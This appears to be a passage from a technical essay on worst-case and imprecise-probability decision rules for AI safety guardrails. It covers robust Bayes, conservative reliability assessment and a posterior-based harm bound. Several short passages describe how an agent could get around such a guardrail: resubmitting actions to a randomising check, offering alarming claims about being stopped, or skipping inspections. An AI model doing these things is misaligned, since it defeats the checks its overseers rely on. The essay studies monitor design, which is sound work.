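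The case for permitting is weaker than the last row suggests, because its two figures come from different hypotheses. Refusing is safer by 0.02 if A is true, and permitting is safer by 0.02 if B is true. A Bayesian would permit the update only if B were more probable than A. Minimax regret measures how much worse each option is than the best option under the same hypothesis, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 0.02 for both, so the two options tie. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with the worst-case rule, although the two agree only in special cases.

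If the guardrail could choose at random, Gamma-minimax would permit the update with probability 3/4. The probability of harm would then be 0.015 under either hypothesis, lower than the worst case for permitting or refusing outright. This is the same hedge as the coin toss with Ellsberg's urns. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, the lowest achievable worst-case expected loss equals the lowest expected loss a Bayesian could achieve against some single mixture of the distributions in the set. In this example the mixture gives A and B equal weight, and both options have a 0.015 probability of harm. In practice, an agent could resubmit the same update to a randomising guardrail until it got through. This problem doesn't arise when refusing carries the same loss under every hypothesis, because randomising then never improves the worst case.

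With a simple cutoff on the maximum, adding a hypothesis can make the guardrail stricter but never more lenient. If the guardrail also counts harm from refusing, a hypothesis under which refusal is disastrous can lead it to permit a dangerous action. Designers would then need to justify the pessimistic hypotheses about both acting and refusing, and an agent seeking approval would have an incentive to supply alarming accounts of what happens if it is stopped.

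### Rules that can leave the choice open

Gamma-minimax nearly always names one action. Three other rules only remove actions that are clearly worse, and may leave several:

- Interval dominance removes an action if its lowest expected loss is higher than another action's highest.
- Maximality, which Walley favoured, removes an action if some other action has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set.
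- E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, keeps an action only if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set.

The Hurwicz mixture, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives weight β to each action's highest expected loss and 1 − β to its lowest, then picks the single action with the lowest total.

We can apply these rules to the original pump update by setting the loss from refusing at 1 and the loss from harm at 100, which gives the cutoff of 0.01. The expected loss from permitting the update is 0.0001 if the update is sound, 0.1 if it occasionally conflicts with older hardware, and 20 if there is a hidden dependency.

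| Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 0.21 for permitting, 1 for refusing | Permit |
| Gamma-minimax | 20 for permitting, 1 for refusing | Refuse |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall 19 for permitting, 1 for refusing | Refuse |
| Interval dominance | The range 0.0001 to 20 includes 1 | Either |
| Maximality | Neither option is better under all three hypotheses | Either |
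| E-admissibility | Each option is best under at least one hypothesis | Either |
| Hurwicz mixture | 20β + 0.0001(1 − β) for permitting, 1 for refusing | Refuse if β is above 0.05 |

As Troffaes shows, maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, and interval dominance agrees with them when the loss from refusing is fixed. Here, all three rules permit an action if its upper probability of harm is below the cutoff, require refusal if its lower probability is above the cutoff, and otherwise leave the choice open. Gamma-minimax requires refusal in all of these open cases.

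*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if every distribution in the set supports it, and subjectively rational if it has the better worst case. Refusing the pump update is rational only in the subjective sense, because two of the three hypotheses favour installing it.

A guardrail needs a convention for the open cases, and a natural one is to ask a person. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes a similar point about calculating what information is worth, where rules that return several options need an extra convention before they yield one number. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) applies interval dominance this way to language models. The model gives a single answer if only one remains undominated and otherwise presents all that remain. The difficulty for a guardrail is the number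 of open cases. As long as an action is harmless under one plausible hypothesis, its lower probability of harm stays near zero and the guardrail can't refuse it on its own, so every action that Gamma-minimax would have refused goes to a person instead.

Levi applied E-admissibility first and then used other considerations, such as security against bad outcomes, to choose among the remaining options. If the second step picks the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss, the result is the same as under Gamma-minimax when there are only two options.

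With three options, Gamma-minimax, E-admissibility and maximality can each give a different answer. Schervish and colleagues consider an event with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. One option pays 1 if the event occurs, another pays 1 if it does not, and the third pays 0.4 for certain. Gamma-minimax picks the sure 0.4, because each bet could have an expected value as low as 0.25. E-admissibility rejects only the sure 0.4, because at every probability one of the bets is worth at least 0.5. Maximality keeps all three, because no option is better than another at every probability. A guardrail faces such a choice if it can install either of two versions of a pump update, each suited to different hardware, or leave the pumps as they are. Gamma-minimax may then leave the pumps alone even though, under every hypothesis, installing one of the versions would be better.

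Troffaes notes that as evidence narrows a credal set, the open-ended rules keep the same actions or fewer, so the number remaining gives some indication of how much is known. But Gamma-minimax usually selects a single action even in complete ignorance, so someone who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the evidence was strong or absent.

The Hurwicz mixture seems a sensible compromise, but someone has to choose β. In the pump example, the decision changes at a β of about 0.05, and the Bayesian average crosses the cutoff at almost the same posterior probability of a hidden dependency. Choosing β therefore requires the fine judgement about weights that the bound was meant to avoid. Minimax regret doesn't require choosing β, but with two options and a fixed loss from refusing, it is equivalent to setting β at one half, which means refusing when the midpoint between the lower and upper probabilities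 exceeds the cutoff. If the lower probability is close to zero, this is about the same as refusing when the upper probability exceeds twice the cutoff.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues that no acceptable rule exists for acting on imprecise probabilities. He imagines someone who cares only about money and is offered two bets in quick succession. One bet loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it does not. The other wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. The person knows that both offers are coming and learns nothing about the weather between them. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person would not turn both down.

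Anyone with a single probability of rain passes this test. The bet against rain is attractive below 60% and the bet on rain is attractive above 40%, so at least one is attractive at any probability. Suppose instead that the person's probability of rain is the interval from 10% to 80%. The lowest expected value is then −$5 for the bet against rain and −$7.50 for the bet on rain. If the person judges each bet separately by its worst case, they reject both and give up a certain $5.

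Elga considers several responses. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the interval, 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45, and a person who accepts that exact price has little reason to object to an exact probability. Another is to narrow the interval after each choice, so that declining the bet against rain commits the person to thinking rain likely. Elga objects that putting on a raincoat would then make people more confident of rain. A person could also plan to take the second bet after declining the first, or judge the two refusals irrational only as a sequence. Elga replies that someone offered the bet on rain faces the same possible gains and losses whether or not they declined an earlier bet, so the same choices must be rational in both cases.

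The argument does not defeat the worst-case rule. Elga (2012) accepts in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that a person who looks ahead escapes the trap. Such a person sees that if they take the bet against rain, they can then lock in a $5 profit by taking the bet on rain. If they decline the first bet, the second will look bad and they will end up with zero. The worst-case rule therefore recommends taking both. Chandler defends imprecise probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* and argues that Elga's case for his principle about sequences of choices falls short.

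Guardrail designers can set aside the question of what perfect rationality requires. Elga says his argument does not count against Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory if the theory is meant for less-than-ideal agents. But a guardrail that judges each action without considering later ones can still reject both of Elga's bets. For example, an agent may want to close one valve and open another. Either step alone might cause a loss of pressure, depending on which hypothesis is true, but the two together are safe. The guardrail refuses the first step and would refuse the second if the agent tried that instead. Letting the agent submit both steps as one action solves this, provided there is some assurance that it will carry out both.

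Permitting one action at a time is less of a problem. Schervish and colleagues prove that under Gamma-minimax, maximality or E-admissibility, if a person strictly prefers each bet in a finite collection to not betting, the collection cannot guarantee a loss. Something similar holds for a guardrail with C = r/L. Under every hypothesis, the expected harm from each permitted action is no greater than the loss from refusing it, and if losses add across actions, the same is true of the totals. The total expected harm can still be large. If 100 permitted actions each have an independent 0.009 probability of harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 60%.

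### Information that makes the worst case worse

Elga's correction mentions another problem with the worst-case rule, which sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. In a simple example from Grünwald and Halpern, a person has to predict whether Y will be 0 or 1 and loses 1 for a wrong answer. The person knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, the person will see another quantity, X, but knows nothing about how X and Y are related.

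The best plan in advance is to ignore X and predict 1, which has an expected loss of 1/3 under every distribution in the set. Once the person has seen X and updated each distribution, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1 (an extreme case of dilation). Under the worst-case rule, the person then chooses between 0 and 1 by tossing a fair coin, which has an expected loss of 1/2. The person knows beforehand that this will happen whatever the value of X. A person who expects to follow the rule after seeing X should therefore be willing to accept up to 1/6 in extra loss to avoid seeing it.

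The unreliable warning sensor from the discussion of dilation puts a guardrail in the same position, because the guardrail refuses an update after either reading but would allow it without one. If harm carries a loss of 100, the example's cutoff of 0.05 implies a loss of 5 for refusing. Installing the update without a reading has an expected loss of only 1, so the operator would do better to switch the sensor off.

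Grünwald and Halpern argue that the two answers belong to two different games. In the first, the bookie chooses a distribution before anyone sees X, and the best strategy is the plan made in advance. In the second, the bookie sees X before choosing, and the best strategy is to update every distribution and then minimize the worst-case expected loss. The observation can help the bookie more than the player. The sensor's reliability does not change after the reading, so the first game fits it better and the guardrail should ignore the reading. The second game is closer to the case of an attacker who sees the same diagnostics as the guardrail before deciding what to sabotage.

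The two games also differ in what one can learn from an observation. In another of their examples, X = 0 is very likely under one distribution and very unlikely under a second. In the first game, seeing X = 0 is strong evidence that the bookie chose the first distribution, but updating each distribution separately makes no use of that evidence.

The conflict disappears if the set is rectangular, a condition Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider formulated in general terms. A set is rectangular if it includes every combination of one member's probabilities for X with any members' probabilities for Y given each value of X. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the best rule after an observation is then also a best rule beforehand. If every distribution also gives each possible observation a positive probability, the same rules are best before and after the observation. But enlarging a set to make it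 rectangular may discard useful knowledge. In the prediction example, the smallest rectangular set containing the original includes every distribution over X and Y. The person no longer knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3, and the worst-case expected loss is 1/2 both before and after seeing X.

A guardrail that evaluates one action at a time, using the information it already has, makes no advance plans that it could later abandon. The downside of gathering information still matters to its designers, because they choose which sensors and inspections feed into the bound before any action is reviewed. It also matters if the agent can influence what information the guardrail receives. An agent trained to get its actions approved could learn to skip an inspection when every possible result would raise the upper probability of harm above the cutoff.

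## Robust Bayes and worst-case priors in safety engineering

Gamma-minimax selects an action even when the evidence is too weak to support one. Robust Bayesian analysis uses the same sets of distributions only to check whether the choice of prior affects the decision. Engineers who assess safety-critical software use their own version, called conservative Bayesian inference. They state what little they are prepared to believe about a system before testing it, then calculate the worst conclusion consistent with that belief and the test results. This method is the closest working precedent for a guardrail that acts on an upper bound.

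### Does the prior matter?

The statistician James Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Berger considers an answer good if any reasonable model and prior would give approximately the same one, a standard that Lavine (1987) takes as a starting point in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*. To check this, an analyst chooses a class of priors and finds the range of answers they give after updating. If the whole range leads to the same decision, the analyst can act without settling which prior is right.

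In *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, Sivaganesan (1993) considers an engineer who wants to know the probability that a type of electronic component lasts more than 800 hours on average. Five of the components lasted 6,500 hours in total. The engineer has a prior but allows for a 10% error in it. Across all the permitted priors, the probability ranges from 0.91 to 0.96. A buyer who requires a probability of 0.9 can therefore accept the components, but at 0.95 the decision depends on the prior. The buyer would then have to test more components or find grounds for narrowing the class of priors.

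Gamma-minimax would have given the second buyer an answer, because it uses only the unfavourable end of the range. For a guardrail with a fixed cutoff, robust Bayes, maximality and E-admissibility all leave the same cases undecided, namely those in which the range of harm probabilities extends both above and below the cutoff.

The result of a robust Bayesian analysis depends on the class of priors it uses. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) lists the properties Berger wanted in such a class. It should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, and big enough to reflect the uncertainty about the prior. These aims conflict. The class of all priors is big enough, but the bounds it gives after updating are usually 0 and 1. A class with a few parameters is easy to handle but may leave out the prior that would have changed the decision.

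### One per cent of doubt

A popular compromise is the contamination class, which Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied in detail. It starts from a base distribution p₀ and mixes in a small share ε of some other distribution q:

p = (1 − ε)p₀ + εq

The number ε expresses how far the analyst distrusts the base distribution. If q can be anything at all, the highest probability of the harm event H comes from a q that makes H certain. Before any data arrive, this gives

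upper P(H) = (1 − ε)p₀(H) + ε

With ε = 0.01, the upper probability of harm is at least 0.01, even if the base distribution treats harm as impossible. A guardrail with a cutoff of 0.01 would therefore refuse every action with a nonzero probability of harm under the base distribution. If the cutoff were one in a million, designers would have to set ε, their doubt about the base distribution, below one in a million to allow any such action. It is hard to see how anyone could defend that much confidence about an unprecedented harm.

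Designers can lower this floor by restricting q. In the pump example, if q can only be one of the three hypotheses, its highest harm probability is 0.2. With the earlier average of 0.0021 as the base figure, the upper probability is about 0.004, and the guardrail permits the update. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) notes that statisticians usually keep the contaminating class from being "too big", for example by admitting only distributions with a single peak. Such a restriction makes sense for the life of a component, but in a guardrail it lowers the bound by excluding possibilities that the designers may have no evidence against.

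Data can shrink the floor. Suppose the base prior puts the harm rate at exactly one in a million, ε is 0.01, and q can put its weight on any harm rate. After 1,000 independent trials without harm, the upper probability of harm on the next trial falls from 0.01 to about 0.0000047. High harm rates now count for little because they make a clean record very improbable, and low rates add little harm. The rate that raises the bound most is around 1 in 1,000, and the weight on q now adds about 0.37 × ε/n to the bound, where n is the number of trials, compared with the full ε before any trials.

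Data that conflict with the base prior widen the range instead. If one of the 1,000 trials had caused harm, the upper probability would be about 0.0018, nearly 400 times higher. The base prior gave such a record a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, so a contaminating rate of about 3 in 1,000, which makes that record far more likely, receives most of the posterior weight. Sivaganesan found the same effect in a standard statistical problem with ε = 0.1. The base prior gave a probability of 0.95 in each case, but the range was 0.945 to 0.951 when the observation was close to what the prior predicted and 0.861 to 0.963 when it was far away. A wide range can therefore be a sign that the base prior is wrong, which a single posterior probability would not show.

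### From Sizewell B to a worst-case prior

In the early 1990s, the safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor originally required the software in its main protection system to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted the revised figure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that people were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. They set out to find when such reasoning is valid.

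Their expert makes a single statement, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 0.0005", and declines to say more. Call the stated limit y and the remaining doubt x, here 0.0005 and 0.1. Infinitely many priors fit the statement. Before any testing, the worst of them puts all the confident weight at y itself and all the doubt on certain failure, so the upper probability of failure on the next demand is

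(1 − x)y + x

This is the contamination formula with x in place of ε, and a small doubt raises the bound just as sharply. For 1 in 1,000 to be a safe figure, the Sizewell experts would have needed 99.91% confidence in a figure of 1 in 10,000.

Testing changes the worst prior, since a system that has survived even one demand is not certain to fail. Bishop and colleagues prove that after n demands without a failure, the worst prior still consists of two points. It keeps the weight 1 − x at y and moves the weight x to some failure probability z. The upper probability of failure on the next demand is the largest value, over all choices of z, of

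[(1 − x)y(1 − y)ⁿ + xz(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ]

The worst z lies between high values, which would be very harmful but are improbable given the clean record, and low values, which fit the record but do little harm. Strigini (2023) explained in a talk that even if this system is one of the unlucky 10%, a long period of safe operation shows that it cannot be very bad.

For the expert with 90% confidence in 0.0005, the worst-case z after 100 failure-free demands is about 0.0108.

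| | Confident part | Doubtful part |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Failure probability | 0.0005 | 0.0108 |
| Probability of 100 demands without failure | 0.951 | 0.338 |
| Posterior weight | 0.962 | 0.038 |
| Contribution to the upper probability | 0.00048 | 0.00041 |

The upper probability of failure on the next demand is 0.00089, the sum of the last row. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives about 0.02 for the same 100 demands, more than twenty times as high, because it does not use the expert's belief.

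Bishop and colleagues calculated the bound for other records and levels of confidence in the same limit of 0.0005:

| Demands without failure | 90% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

The first few harmless trials lower the upper probability the most. A guardrail with a cutoff of 0.01 could permit an action after five harmless trials at 90% confidence, when the upper probability is 0.0076. With no trials, it would have to refuse even at 99% confidence, and whether it could permit the action would depend on whether the doubt was nearer 0.9% or 1%. That distinction is even finer than the one the average required for the hidden dependency in the pump example. A partial belief is therefore no easier to use than a point estimate when a harm has no comparable trials.

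The bound never falls below y, however long the system runs without failure, because the worst-case prior gives no probability to values below y. The expert can remove this limit by giving some probability to the system having no faults. If 50 of the 90 percentage points of confidence go to this possibility, 1,000 demands without failure lower the bound to 0.00019. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable saying that a simple, formally verified system may have no faults than saying that a complex one has a tiny failure rate. Designers might believe that a short program that blocks a fixed list of commands has no faults, but it would be strange to believe this about a large neural network.

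The worst prior also changes with the record. After 1,000 clean demands, the worst z is about 0.0015 instead of 0.0108, so no single sceptic holds both priors. The method in effect lets the bookie of the previous section choose the prior after seeing the results. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, reply that nobody has to hold the worst prior, and that it is enough that somebody could have held it consistently with the stated belief, since their remaining doubts would then be legitimate. The bound also becomes less extreme as the assessor specifies more of their prior belief. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the bound converges to the ordinary Bayesian answer as the partial belief approaches a complete prior, just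 as the bound from a contamination model does when ε shrinks to zero.

### What 90% confidence is worth in miles

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to a harder case, self-driving cars, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). They asked how far a fleet must drive without a fatality to support 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In their example, the manufacturer aims for a rate one hundred times lower and has some prior confidence that it has reached it.

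This is a different question from the probability of failure on the next demand, so the worst prior is different too. It puts the probability given by the prior confidence exactly at the manufacturer's goal and the rest just above the human rate, where miles without a fatality do least to rule it out. With 90% prior confidence, the odds that the cars meet the claim start at 9 to 1, and it takes 69 million miles without a fatality to raise them to the required 19 to 1. With 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and it takes 476 million miles. A classical calculation by the RAND Corporation, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million miles.

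Raising the assessor's prior confidence from 10% to 90% reduces the required driving by about 407 million miles. The worst-case method requires the same mileage as the classical method when prior confidence is just under 50%, and fewer miles above that. A worst-case method can therefore require less testing than a standard one, and here the reduction comes entirely from what the assessor believed before the cars went on the road.

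The method is much stricter after a fatality. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one fatality, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of about 0.41 fatalities per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the manufacturer's original goal, for the same reason that the bound in the worked case never falls below y.

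### Where the belief comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in the goal could come from simulations, or from verifying a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without relying on machine learning. They acknowledge that it is still an unsolved problem to support beliefs strong enough for the safety people want from these cars. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for eliciting expert judgement, which make the judgement more transparent and less prone to bias. They add that the evidence may not determine a single figure, and that assessors should repeat the analysis for any other values they could defend.

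Confident expert assessments of safety have sometimes been badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that even intensive and expensive analyses are "so often wrong". In a 2023 talk, he proposed studying the history of such claims to learn how much doubt is warranted for each kind of system and claim. Researchers could then base x partly on data, for example by taking systems whose assessors were 90% confident and counting how many turned out worse than claimed. Aviation and nuclear power have decades of assessments to examine, but AI agents have very few.

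The trials also need justifying. Bishop and colleagues assume that the trials represent real use and that whoever checks the results recognises every failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that every trial must use the same version of the software, which is hard to achieve with AI models that developers update every few months.

The standard formula also treats the trials as independent. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), this can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software may be very likely to pass a long test even when its failure probability in use is too high. In the worked case, if all 100 demands repeated the same conditions, they would count as only one, and the upper probability would be 0.027 instead of 0.00089. Under the paper's remedy, the assessor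 states a degree of confidence in independence and includes it in the worst-case analysis, but must then defend that belief too.

### Language models and a safety monitor

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply sets of priors to language models. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing, for a stated mix of tasks. The mix matters because a model that is reliable for a lawyer may not be for a programmer. Their method groups tasks into domains such as coding and subdomains such as Python and C++, so that results in one subdomain inform the estimate for another in the same domain. The result is a range of posterior answers, as in robust Bayes.

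Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. They say that agentic workflows, in which earlier outcomes affect later ones through memory or tools, need a fundamentally different model. The agent that maintains the water company's computers works this way, so a long series of successful tasks may be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials.

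Salako and Muhammad's example is closer to a guardrail. A monitor in a self-driving car checks each manoeuvre that the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous. These failures are difficult to identify because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation, and the method does not account for errors in these reconstructions. The same problem arises when a guardrail refuses an agent's action.

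In one of their scenarios, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's overall error probability meets a very strict target, and assumes that this probability cannot be below some tiny positive limit. The monitor runs without error for long enough to raise the assessor's worst-case confidence to 95%, then makes one error. If the log records the type of error, the worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no later record, however long, can restore it. This happens because, under the worst prior, a monitor that meets the target never makes that type of error, so a single one proves that the monitor does not meet it.

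If the log records only that an error occurred, the assessor's confidence falls but can recover. The assessor can therefore reach a more favourable conclusion from the less informative log, and Salako and Muhammad warn that sparse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use the data conservatively. The collapse to zero also illustrates a wider problem with specifying only a few features of a prior. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) proves that, for some classes of priors specified this way, the conclusions can be extremely sensitive to details the analyst left open.

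Salako and Muhammad avoid the collapse by having the assessor assume that even a good monitor makes each type of error with at least some minimum probability. They suggest supporting this assumption with separate evidence for each type, since even the best pedestrian detectors, for example, still miss people and raise false alarms. The assumption makes the result more lenient, because an error that a good monitor would sometimes make is weaker evidence that the monitor is bad.

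## The maximum over plausible hypotheses and what it guarantees

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few facts about the prior and accepts the worst case over all priors consistent with them. By contrast, the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 starts with one complete prior over hypotheses, updates it by Bayes' rule, and takes the worst case over the hypotheses whose posterior probability is still large enough. They prove that the resulting maximum is probably at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided that the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis set (realizability) and had a large enough prior probability. The second condition is harder to meet than it may seem. The final version of the paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

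### Two cautious learners

Michael Cohen, one of the paper's authors, had already used the idea for agents that choose their own actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a "pessimistic" reinforcement learner, an agent that learns to collect reward. The agent keeps a posterior over models of its environment. At each step, it takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share β of the posterior, then follows the plan with the best worst case among them. This is Gamma-minimax with rewards in place of losses. Such an agent has little reason to explore, so it sometimes lets a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, choose the action.

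A sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cause an event that has never happened before. To see why, take any such event E that its models are rich enough to detect. Now imagine a copy of the true model that differs in one respect: once E happens, reward is zero for ever. Until then both make the same predictions, so no data can separate them and the ratio of their posteriors stays at its initial value, c. If β is close enough to 1, the copy remains among the models the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or calls the mentor. The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

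(1 − β) / (c × prior of the true model)

If the true model has a prior of 0.1 and the copy's prior is a hundredth of that, keeping the limit at 5% requires a β of 0.99995. Designers do not have to list the events they fear, but the agent also avoids new events they would welcome, for the same reason it avoids disasters.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied the same caution to an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. The agent gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to act. Bengio and colleagues later adopted this paper's rule for deciding which models are plausible.

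In a simulation, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients, using about half a million possible models of the travel agent's habits. It asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left in any of 20 runs. A theorem limits the number of such queries, but the limit grows with the cube of 1/α, and at the simulation's α of 10⁻¹⁴ it far exceeds the number of steps in a run. The low number of queries is therefore encouraging, but it comes from one small example and the theorem does not guarantee it.

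### When observations are independent

Bengio and colleagues begin with data that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They assume that the hypotheses can be listed, even if the list is infinite, and that no two of them describe the same distribution. As data accumulate, the posterior of the true hypothesis then approaches 1. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the hypothesis with the largest value of

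posterior × probability of harm

and compares that hypothesis's probability of harm with the cutoff. They prove that, after some number of observations N, this figure is never lower than the true probability of harm.

After enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior. The selected hypothesis has at least as large a product of posterior and probability of harm as the true one, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.

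In the pump example, the products, which are also the contributions to the average, are 0.0000009 for a sound update, 0.00009 for an occasional conflict and 0.002 for a hidden dependency. The guardrail selects the hidden dependency, takes its harm probability of 0.2 and refuses the update. If the posterior of the hidden dependency fell below 0.00045, the occasional conflict would have the largest product, and the guardrail would use its harm probability of 0.001 instead.

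This result is weak because nobody knows N. Once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, designers could use the most probable hypothesis and get exactly the right answer. Multiplying the posterior by the probability of harm adds caution only before that point, when the theorem guarantees nothing.

N can also be very large when harm is rare, because each trial then does little to distinguish similar harm rates, as in Kaur's example of 520 test prompts. The relative entropy is the average amount each trial adds to the logarithm of the odds on the true rate. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the rival rate is 1 in 2,000, the relative entropy is about 0.0002, so multiplying the odds by 100 takes about 24,000 trials.

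### Why the truth rarely loses much ground

An agent's observations are not independent draws, because they depend on its past actions and on what the guardrail has refused. So the posterior probability of the true hypothesis may never approach 1, since a false hypothesis can agree with it about everything the agent will ever observe. Bengio and colleagues instead prove that the true hypothesis's posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior.

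Suppose the update really does have a hidden dependency that makes each installation fail with probability 0.2, and the guardrail gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.1. The only rival hypothesis is that the update is sound and never fails. A trouble-free installation lowers the posterior of the true hypothesis from 0.1 to about 0.082, and a failure raises it to 1. The posterior therefore moves slightly in the wrong direction four times out of five.

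The inverse of the posterior measures this balance. It starts at 10, rises to 12.25 after a trouble-free installation and falls to 1 after a failure. Its expected value after one installation is 0.8 × 12.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 10, the same as its starting value.

The same cancellation works for any set of hypotheses. Write P(j) for the current posterior of hypothesis j, and p_j(z) for the probability it gives to the next observation z. After observing z, the inverse posterior of the truth is

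[sum over j of P(j) × p_j(z)] / [P(true) × p_true(z)]

To find the expected value, we multiply this by p_true(z), the true probability of z, which cancels the p_true(z) already there, and add up over all z. The remaining probabilities add up to 1 for each hypothesis, and the posteriors also add up to 1, which leaves 1/P(true), the current value. If some observations have zero probability under the true hypothesis but not under others, the sum omits them and the expected value may be lower. 1/P(true) is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value.

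Ville's inequality states that the probability of a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaching k times its starting value is at most 1/k. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes this as the sequential counterpart of Markov's inequality, which limits the chance of a large value at a single moment. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share whose price is never expected to rise. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and selling only at that price, which contradicts the assumption.

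With k = 1/δ, the inequality gives a floor for the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

posterior of the truth ≥ δ × prior of the truth

For the hidden dependency with a prior of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the floor is 0.005. Fourteen trouble-free installations in a row would push the posterior below that floor. If the dependency is real, the probability of such a run is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, just under the inequality's bound of 5%.

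No better floor is possible in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which two hypotheses differ only in the probability they assign to the first observation, which is δ under the true hypothesis and 1 under the other. If that observation occurs and the true hypothesis had a small prior, its posterior drops to about δ times the prior. It stays there forever because the two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to everything that follows.

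The floor holds at all times simultaneously, which suits a guardrail that runs before every action. If each of 1,000 checks had a separate 95% guarantee, about 50 could fail.

### A bound that can exceed 1

The simplest way to use the floor is to divide by it. As long as the posterior of the truth stays at or above δ times its prior,

true probability of harm ≤ max (posterior × probability of harm) / (δ × prior of the truth)

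with the maximum taken over all hypotheses. In the pump example the largest product is 0.002. If δ is 0.05 and the truth had a prior of 0.1, the bound is 0.002/0.005 = 0.4. If the truth had a prior of 0.01, the bound is 4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The bound can exceed 1 because the division treats every hypothesis as if its posterior had fallen to the floor. Dividing by a floor of 0.005 multiplies every product of posterior and harm probability by 200. A hypothesis with a posterior close to 1 and a 1% probability of harm then has a value of about 2 in the comparison, although its posterior needs no correction.

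The average harm probability can provide a similar guarantee. It includes the product for the true hypothesis, so it is at least that large, and dividing it by the same floor also gives an upper bound. In the pump example this bound is about 0.42, only slightly worse than 0.4. A guardrail that used the average with a cutoff 200 times lower would therefore give the same kind of protection. The guarantee comes from the assumed minimum prior of the truth, with or without a maximum.

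### The plausible set

Bengio and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by using the floor only to decide which hypotheses count. They rank the hypotheses from the highest posterior to the lowest. A hypothesis belongs to the plausible set if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all hypotheses ranked above it)

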